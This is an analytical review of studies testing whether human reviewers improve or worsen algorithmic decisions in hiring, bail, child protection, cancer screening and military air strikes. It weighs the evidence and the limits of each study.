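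Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. But the chance to change it made their forecasts slightly worse, when a safeguard is supposed to improve them. They missed the student's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04). Using the algorithm more often didn't make up for this loss, because the algorithm was no better than the human alternative.

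These participants changed 63% of the recommendations overall, including 60% of the least accurate quarter and 64% of the rest. When they did change one of the least accurate recommendations, they moved it by less (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

A likely reason is that participants were given the same nine facts about each student that the model used, and those facts would not have distinguished a student who went on to do far better than they suggest. The experiment is weaker evidence against reviewers who have information the model lacks.

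### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Most participants in these experiments had no professional experience of the decisions they were making. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, instead tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third decided alone. Another third had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

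The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed, and the applicant earned money for being chosen.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and against Italians. The warning seems to have made little difference, because participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They followed neither closely, and even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

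Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by a biased system. They compared professionals who used the generic AI with professionals who decided alone, so their result shows that introducing such a system can harm women even when a professional makes every decision. But women might have fared considerably worse if the AI had decided by itself, because it strongly favoured men and the professionals often ignored it.

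Reviewers' own prejudices might also determine which advice they accept. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, among others, on this "selective adherence", in which people rely on advice more when it supports what they already believe. To look for a related effect, they asked the professionals beforehand which types of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced the professionals' choices, but no more with either AI than without one, so the machine's bias added to their own without amplifying it. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Effective oversight requires reviewers who intend to protect applicants, and it is not clear that reviewers like these do.

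Results were more favourable in a study of recruiters at work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. An AI system suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy, and the recruiter could examine the list or skip it and search the database. Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means parity and a lower figure means women are underrepresented.

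| How the candidates were chosen | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, taking the top of its list | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone, skipping the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiter examining the list, then searching | 0.854 |

Recruiters who examined the list also searched for other candidates, so their selections from the list itself are the closest equivalent to an approval step. Those selections had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for the top of the list for the same vacancies. The recruiters therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity.

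Recruiters chose whether to consult the AI for each vacancy, partly according to the vacancy's difficulty and industry, so this was not a randomised experiment. Their choices may account for some of the difference between the last two rows of the table. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw each applicant's gender. Hiding gender may have protected women more than the recruiters' judgment did. The ratio covers only who was contacted, and Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs. Equal contact rates would also not show that recruiters had found the most suitable people.

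### Remedies

Developers often try to help reviewers by explaining a recommendation or showing how confident the AI is. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to performance in the pooled experiments. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants notice the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average. This suggests that explanations may fail to improve decisions because people can recognize poor advice without knowing the right answer.

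Feedback on past decisions worked better in the same experiment, improving participants' decisions and their ability to identify bias. Walter gives no effect sizes and recommends feedback mainly where the algorithm, task, data and reviewer stay the same. Feedback also requires someone to find out which decisions were wrong, and a benefits office may never learn that it wrongly refused a tenant who did not appeal.

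Another approach is to change how and when people see the advice. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several arrangements with lay participants who predicted the behaviour of defendants and borrowers. Almost all the arrangements led to more accurate predictions than participants made unaided. But no arrangement led participants to rely more on the score when it was more accurate, or eliminated racial bias in how they used it. According to Agudo and colleagues, the most accurate pretrial predictions came from participants who made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the score.

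Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer is a form of forced reflection, meant to keep that answer from anchoring people's judgment. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants had to identify which ingredient in a dish had the most carbohydrate. When the AI was wrong, participants who had answered before seeing its suggestion performed better and followed it less often, though some still did.

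Agudo and colleagues then tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, 150 lay participants in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the correct assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment.

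| Participants who were right | Saw the AI's assessment first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, in the case where the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgment, in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's assessment, in the case where it was wrong | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The large advantage for judging first in the first row was measured before that group had seen the wrong assessment. Once they saw it, the share who were right fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. The second row shows that people who judge without the machine also lose its help when it is right.

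The third row can be read as a catch rate, and it is much lower than the number of rejections would suggest. Of the 150 participants, 125 overrode the wrong assessment, yet fewer than half of either group ended with the right answer. Many overrides failed to correct the error because participants moved from one extreme only as far as "medium".

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases. The AI's assessment was wrong in three of them, and the witness statements pointed more clearly to guilt or innocence than in the first experiment. Participants who judged a case before seeing the AI's assessment again made better initial judgments. When the statements indicated innocence and the AI suggested guilt, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the assessment. But when participants then confirmed or changed the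 AI's assessments, only 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others. The apparent disadvantage of judging first when the AI was right was no longer statistically significant.

Agudo and colleagues suggest a different order, in which the person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an auditor or committee resolves any disagreement. They didn't test this arrangement, but their participants often abandoned a correct judgment when a machine contradicted it, which gives some reason to think the third party matters.

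### Limits of the laboratory

Some of the cases were invented and others came from real records, but almost none of the decisions had consequences for the people they were about, though the Joint Research Centre's applicants could win or lose a few euros. A participant who wrongly labelled a defendant dangerous lost a few cents of bonus. The experiments also left out the personal consequences of overriding a machine, and anything that might make real officials more careful, such as having to face someone they had refused.

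Training was also short. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, half the participants finished the tutorial, the surveys and all 25 predictions within 12 minutes. An experienced official may recognise errors that these participants could not. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as lay people, and that lay participants in earlier experiments used risk scores much as judges did. The Joint Research Centre's results partly support this reply, since its participants were professionals and a biased system still influenced them.

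Other features of the design probably make reviewers look better than they would be at work. In the Spanish experiments, the AI was wrong in a third of cases and the evidence against it was plain. Few agencies would use a system that was wrong so often, and rarer errors are easier to miss. The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending among prisoners in Catalonia. Agudo and colleagues report that officials there disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases. This suggests that officials are less willing to override the tool than the participants were, though it doesn't show what share of its errors they catch.

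Most of these studies also use accuracy as a proxy for harm. In the 2019 pretrial experiment, participants lost the same bonus for rating a harmless defendant dangerous as for rating a dangerous one harmless. Few of the people affected would weigh the two errors equally, which is why the break-even condition includes a weight. The pooled losses that Vaccaro and colleagues report combine both kinds of error in a single score, so we can't tell from them how often reviewers who lowered accuracy still protected people.

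## Field trials and natural experiments with real decisions

Field studies follow real families, defendants and patients, so they can show whether people came to harm. But researchers can't choose cases whose outcomes they already know, as they often do in the laboratory, and some of the outcomes they need to measure never happen.

### The selective-labels problem

Suppose a judge releases 750 of 1,000 arrested people before trial and jails the other 250. Police later arrest 150 of the 750 for a new offence, but we can't know how the 250 would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem* because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes (the "labels") can be observed.

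It is hard to compare a judge with an algorithm because, when the algorithm would have released people the judge jailed, no one can observe how many of them would have offended. Researchers can't safely assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same criminal record. The judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the record, such as a threat made in court.

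Randomly assigning the tool to cases solves part of the problem. For example, a judge might see a risk score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and decide another 1,000 without it.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and later arrested | 150 | 120 |
| Released and not arrested | 600 | 580 |
| Jailed | 250 | 300 |

Because the two groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. With the score, the judge released 20 fewer of them and so must have jailed 20 more. The score therefore prevented 30 releases that would have led to an arrest and caused 20 needless detentions, though the total number of needless detentions is unknown. The score did more good than harm if a needless detention is less than 1.5 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues prove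 in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that this reasoning works as long as the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

The same data give a range for how the algorithm would have done alone. If the judge released someone whom the algorithm would have jailed, the outcome is on record. If both would have jailed the person, the two do equally well. The only outcomes missing from the comparison are those of people whom the judge jailed and the algorithm would have released. A researcher can find the two ends of the range by assuming first that all of these people would have offended, then that none would have.

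Random assignment of cases to judges also lets researchers estimate how many of the defendants on whom judges differ would offend if released. Suppose a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and 60 of them offend, while a lenient judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000 and 120 offend. The extra 200 releases added 60 offenders, which suggests that about 30% of the people on whom the two judges differ would offend. This assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, which is only roughly true of real judges. Other studies use natural experiments, in which similar cases are treated differently because of something the researchers did not arrange, such as a software fault, a new rule, or YouTube's heavier reliance on automation in 2020.

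### A randomised trial at a child-protection hotline

The best evidence that a person and a machine can protect people together comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about six social workers there meet every weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomly selected the families for which a team could see a risk score from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, using the family's past records but not the new allegation. Teams could ignore it. They wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases in which they could see it.

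Grimon and Mills linked the 4,681 children in the trial to statewide hospital records. Among the 3,431 children reported in the first year, those whose teams could see the score later averaged 0.15 hospital visits for injuries, 29% fewer than the 0.21 for the others. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Access to the score also cut the number of children with the most extreme records of harm by about two thirds. Hospital records largely avoid the selective-labels problem here, because a hospital records a broken arm whether or not anyone investigated the family.

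Teams with the score investigated different families, but they did not investigate more families or more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than those passed over by teams without the score, though the evidence for this is weaker. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, up from 6% when teams did not. Meeting notes show that teams with the score talked more about siblings, custody and what was new in the report. Grimon and Mills think that a ready summary of the family's history may have left teams more time to discuss the current allegation. If so, the workers added information that the machine did not have, which is when theory predicts a reviewer can help most.

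There are some reasons for caution. The researchers specified their hospital outcomes in September 2022, when they had just obtained the codebooks, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials. They had not planned to restrict the main analysis to children reported in the first year, although the result also holds for the full sample. The workers had helped design the tool, knew what it left out, and had to reach unanimous decisions, so the result may not carry over to an agency that buys the same software without these conditions.

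The trial also compares teams that had the score with teams that did not, so it doesn't directly show whether the workers made the tool safer. The algorithm never decided a case alone, because state law requires investigation of some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that no child would have been worse off if it had skipped families the workers investigated. Even so, workers with the score did at least as well as the algorithm alone under most realistic assumptions, though the difference was not statistically significant.

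The results by race are in the same direction. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with below-average scores. With the score, this gap almost disappeared. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, because the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. The algorithm alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to them.

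### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Colorado trial could not test whether workers catch a machine's errors, because nobody knew which scores were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a test possible. The county's hotline began using a similar score in August 2016, and staff later discovered that the system had been reading some of the data about families as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each screener saw with the score the system should have shown. This is the study Green cites as an exception to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms.

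The screeners often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among cases with a middling displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, but only about 30% if the displayed score was correct or too high. The investigations largely supported these decisions, as more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that band.

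The screeners gave less protection to families whose scores were mistakenly high. The system flagged the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so most wrongly flagged families still faced an investigation. Among cases with mid-range scores, screeners treated those with overstated scores much like those with correct ones.

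This doesn't prove that screeners noticed a fault. They may have paid little attention to the score and reacted to what the caller said, which would tend to agree with the correct score. The result for the family is the same either way, but if screeners didn't notice the fault, an agency can't count on them to report the next one. The correct score is itself a prediction, so a decision that matches it isn't necessarily right. Some scores differed because information about a family changed as its case developed, so an investigation could have affected the correct score. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe these changes mattered less than the fault.

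The researchers suggest that the screeners did well because they heard the call and could look up the original records, which the fault had not affected. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score, and a screener hired later might not develop the same skill. The same three researchers later returned to the episode and called decisions like the screeners' "corrective overrides" (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022).

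Opponents of these tools feared that an algorithm built on the records of a system with racial disparities would make those disparities worse, as Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after Allegheny introduced its score, the share of cases sent for investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with the algorithm's, which is closer to testing an approval step. They found that the workers' overrides narrowed the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. A narrower gap spares some families an intrusive visit, but it doesn't show whether the workers chose the right families to leave uninvestigated.

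### Judges who override an algorithm

Overrides look much worse in a study of bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. To deal with selective labels, it uses differences in how often judges released comparable defendants. When overriding, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those judges were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

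This is the clearest evidence that the value of a human in the loop depends on who the human is. The better judges seem to have had information the algorithm lacked. Grimon and Mills cite an earlier version of the study as evidence that skilled people can improve on an algorithm by considering a defendant's mental health, addictions and finances. A court could in principle make use of what these judges know, for instance by letting only judges with a good record override the algorithm on their own. It would first have to check that their advantage continued in new cases, because among many judges a few will do well by luck. The percentages are shares of judges, so they don't measure what share of defendants was better or worse off.

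Making judges more answerable to the public did not solve the problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a second study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), looked at judges who faced a competitive partisan election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual habits soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct barely changed. The shift in the judges' decisions fits the theory that reviewers avoid mistakes they can be blamed for.

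### Judge, judge with score, and algorithm alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied Dane County, Wisconsin, reached a conclusion more favourable to judges. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature, with no deposit, or sets cash bail, which some people can't pay. In randomly chosen cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and eight or nine facts about a person's criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit any new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

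The judge set cash bail in 25% of 943 cases without the tool and in 26% of 948 cases with it. The tool recommended cash bail in 36%. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70% to 75%, but did not detectably change the number of mistakes. Here a mistake means setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble, or releasing someone who did.

The algorithm alone would have set cash bail needlessly more often than the judge, especially for non-white people. Whether this makes it worse overall depends on how much a needless demand for cash matters compared with a release that goes wrong, which is the weight *w* from the break-even condition. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the unaided judge was clearly better if *w* was at least 0.35 where the risk is a new violent crime, or at least 1.63 where the risk is a missed court date. Below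 those values, the results were inconclusive. They found no weight between 0.01 and 100 at which the algorithm was clearly better.

Part of the judge's advantage comes from leniency. Only about 5% of the people in the study had a new violent crime on record afterwards. If that share would be similar had everyone been released, a rule that sets cash bail for 36% of people must be wrong about at least 31% of people, and one that sets it for 25% must be wrong about at least 20%. Releasing everyone would be wrong about only 5%. When violent crime is this rare, whoever sets bail less often tends to make fewer mistakes, even if they are no better at telling dangerous people from harmless ones. But the algorithm's extra strictness also did not detectably reduce the number of releases that went wrong.

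The study also tested Llama 3, an older large language model, which was also harsher than the judge. Llama received only a list of 12 characteristics, whereas the judge conducted the hearing, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model with the full file would decide. All these results come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases.

### Advice that changed decisions without improving results

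Two statewide studies show that judges respond to algorithms, though not always as legislators hoped. Virginia gave judges risk assessments for felony sentencing and told them explicitly that the assessments should help reduce the prison population. In the first version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

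In the 2024 version, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. They attribute this partly to judges departing from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest they had other aims. Those departures are mistakes only if the sole purpose of a sentence is to prevent future crime. A judge who considers what a defendant deserves, or their chance of a fresh start, will sometimes have a good reason to ignore an accurate prediction. The study is therefore good evidence that the reform failed to do what the state wanted, but weaker evidence that defendants would have been better off without the judges' discretion.

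In Kentucky, the effect of a recommendation can be separated from the effect of a prediction. Judges there already saw risk scores when setting bail. From June 2011 they also received recommendations, but only for people whose scores fell below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous newsletter, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Since the scores stayed the same, any change near the cut-off came from the recommendation. Albright found that advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, probably because judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if a release goes wrong. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this kind of pressure is harmful, but in Kentucky it got more people out of jail on easier terms.

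The benefit was unequal. Albright (2023) reports that the lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the paper, attribute this to judges in whiter counties following the advice more often and to judges generally overriding low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. Overrides therefore increased a racial disparity in Kentucky but reduced one in Allegheny County, so neither result can serve as a general rule about human discretion.

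American immigration detention is a harsher test of human oversight because the tool itself changed. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, the software that advised officers whether to detain or release people stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers could still override it, but they did so only slightly more often than before, even though it now recommended detention much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release, so the second layer of human review removed some of the protection provided by the first. The officers may have been following what they took to be agency policy, not simply trusting the software, but in either case human review failed as a safeguard for the people detained.

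### Why the bail studies disagree

Reviews of this literature agree that the tools have changed less than their supporters expected. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments* attributes the small impact on bail and detention to judges frequently ignoring the advice. Ignoring it does some harm to defendants and the public if most judges override badly, as Angelova and colleagues found, but protects people if the algorithm is worse than the judge, as in Dane County.

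| Study | Decision and place | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail, an American city | Judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations | 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm, 10% do better |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Bail, Dane County | Judge, judge with score, algorithm alone | The score makes no detectable difference; the algorithm sets more needless cash bail |
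| Stevenson and Doleac | Sentencing, Virginia | Sentencing with and without risk assessment | Sentences change; no detectable gain in safety or fall in imprisonment |
| Albright | Bail, Kentucky | Score plus recommendation with score alone | Lenient decisions rise by 30–40% in marginal cases |

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they compare different things. Only the first two compare people's decisions with the algorithm's, so only they bear on whether a judge's approval adds anything. The Virginia and Kentucky studies show what happens when a state gives its judges more advice. Their results can also differ from Dane County's without contradicting them. Albright measured the effect on people near a cut-off, whose cases could easily go either way, while the small change in Dane County is an average that includes many cases in which the judge would have ignored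 any advice. Kentucky's recommendations also made lenient decisions easier for judges to defend, whereas Dane County's were usually harsher than the judge's own decisions.

The choice of judges may explain most of the remaining difference between the studies. According to Grimon and Mills, the Dane County trial evaluated a single judge. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, the trial might by chance have picked one who can, and both studies would be right about the judges they examined. The measure also matters, because the count of mistakes in Dane County favours a lenient decision-maker. To find out who predicts better, researchers need to compare judge and algorithm at the same release rate.

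These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them together. The algorithms also differed, and a judge who beats a simple formula might not beat a better one. A trial with many judges, one algorithm and several release rates could resolve much of this uncertainty. Until then, a court can't tell from the published averages whether its own judges protect defendants, but it could find out by studying their overrides.

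### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Medical trials have followed far more of the people affected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that tested whether AI could help screen women for breast cancer. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every scan (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The AI sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and also helped the radiologists find cancers.

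Screening has a selective-labels problem too, because a woman whose scan looks clear doesn't have a biopsy. The researchers therefore waited and counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening is due, and include cancers that the readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial's goal was only to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and the result met that goal.

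Screening with AI also found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, according to the medical reference service epocrates. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer were correctly cleared. The extra detections therefore came from better distinguishing women with cancer from those without it, rather than from a looser threshold. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer invasive tumours and fewer larger ones, and the radiologists had less reading to do.

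The trial tested AI alongside human readers. For some scans, the AI replaced the second radiologist, which suggests that a second human check can add less than a good machine does. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the results can't show how many cancers the radiologist caught that the AI would have missed, or how many of the AI's correct warnings the radiologist dismissed.

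## Casualty records and investigations of air strikes approved by people

No armed force seems to have tested human review of air strikes in a randomised trial. The evidence comes from counts of the dead and inquiries into single strikes. It also has a selective-labels problem, because casualty records cover only the strikes that somebody approved. If an officer notices children in a drone's video and calls off an attack, those children don't appear in the records. The records can show some of the mistakes that reviewers let through, but not how many they stopped. Researchers also can't use them to compare a person and machine with a machine alone, because people approved all of these strikes.

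### How people approve a strike

The American military divides an attack into six steps, which Baptist News Global lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Analysts find a possible target, fix its position and track it. A commander then decides whether to strike it and with what weapon, but by then other people and machines have determined most of what the commander knows. Afterwards, somebody is supposed to assess the result.

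Reviewers of a missile strike on a preselected target, such as a barracks, work from files. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual American process, based on interviews with former military leaders. Analysts identify the site from intelligence reports and satellite images and add it to a list that the regional command has built over decades. Military lawyers examine the list and would remove any building they knew to be a school. In the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, reviewers look at the target again and, if something seems odd, can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Target vetting, a further check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting.

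Drone strikes more often target a person or a vehicle. The crew, the analysts and the commander watch the target live, so they can see things that aren't in the file, such as a passenger getting in. But the picture may be poor, the vehicle may be about to disappear, and they have to interpret the behaviour of strangers from above. They can hold fire until the last moment, whereas with a missile aimed at a building hundreds of kilometres away, the last good chance to notice a mistake is usually when people review the file.

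Both kinds of strike use AI through Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 with software for detecting people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes a second part, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine data from drones, radar, satellites and text on one screen. Albergotti reports that staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, and that it can suggest targets, rank them and propose weapons. Pentagon officials stress that the system does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

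Maven's early detections were often wrong. According to Pentagon data made public in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions are probably better. The larger change for reviewers is speed. After four years of development, 20 people using Maven could match a team of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, according to Baptist News Global. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quotes an officer who described quickly agreeing with the algorithm again and again: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that pace, the officer had little chance of catching a wrong suggestion.

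Maven can also endanger people whom nobody would otherwise have considered attacking. In 2019, American forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm, said the men inside were on their way home from work at an olive press. His two friends died. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had detected the vehicle without establishing who was in it, and in such a case an approval step offers protection only if the commander can tell a farm worker's car from a fighter's.

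### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm from local reports and official statements, keeps a database of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. In November 2026 it published Shabibi's comparison of the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The Intercept also ran the piece, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below take their figures from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

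| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the extra deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19. The rise in the rate may be partly chance. One strike in seven is about nine of the 64, one in five is about 31 of the 153, and a gap of that size would appear fairly often between two groups this small even if the risk per strike had not changed.

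For a family in a Somali village, the number of strikes matters as much as the risk of each one. Shabibi points out that more strikes are consistent with Maven's goals, which include finding more targets and attacking them sooner. But the increase is difficult to attribute to Maven because, according to Kraus, the special operations forces who first received the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. Only later did they find that it could sometimes help them. Some of the strikes after December 2017 therefore took place without it, and nobody outside the military knows how many.

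Even the military may not know which strikes used AI. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes. Without a record of which strikes involved Maven, no one can compare them with those that didn't, in Somalia or anywhere else.

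Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures can't rule out that even more people would have died without it, but they make a large protective effect unlikely, at least for the early software.

### The near-certainty rule

The rules for approving strikes also changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This lifted an Obama-era rule that officials could approve a strike only if they were nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who headed American special operations in Africa at the time, said that the burden of proof had changed dramatically. The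 administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use more private contractors.

People approved strikes in Somalia throughout the four years, so the increase in deaths can't be due to removing human approval. It may be due to a change in what officials had to believe before approving a strike. In signal detection terms, the near-certainty rule set a stricter threshold than the looser test, which spares more civilians but lets more fighters escape.

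The timing prevents a clean test of this explanation. The looser rule applied for more than eight of the 24 months before Maven arrived, so the "before" figures already include some of its effect. If the rule mattered, a comparison starting in March 2017 might show a larger increase.

President Obama announced the rule in May 2013. American drone strikes in Pakistan killed dozens of civilians a year in 2010 and 2011 and almost none in 2013 and 2014, according to minimum counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom. Most of the fall came before the announcement, and the number of strikes was falling too. The rule may have helped preserve an improvement that officials had already begun.

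The record for 2016, when the rule was in force, compares well with Somalia's later figures. The US government counted one non-combatant killed in 53 strikes outside areas of active hostilities, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. The Bureau counted four to six civilians killed in 49 strikes in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan, or about 0.1 per strike. However, the rule did not prevent serious misidentification. In September 2016, an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

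A longer comparison gives the opposite result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports that Airwars linked 67 actions in Somalia under Presidents Bush and Obama to at least 59 alleged civilian deaths, and 276 actions in Trump's first term to at least 134. The minimum number of alleged deaths per action therefore fell from 0.88 to 0.49. These totals are weak evidence of the near-certainty rule's effect, because they include ground operations and about six of the ten earlier years came before the rule. The result also depends heavily on when the comparison starts. The standard an approver applies plausibly matters more than the presence of an approver, but the available counts are too rough to prove it.

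### Who counts the dead

The counts themselves are in dispute, usually between the force that carried out the strikes and people who investigated them from outside.

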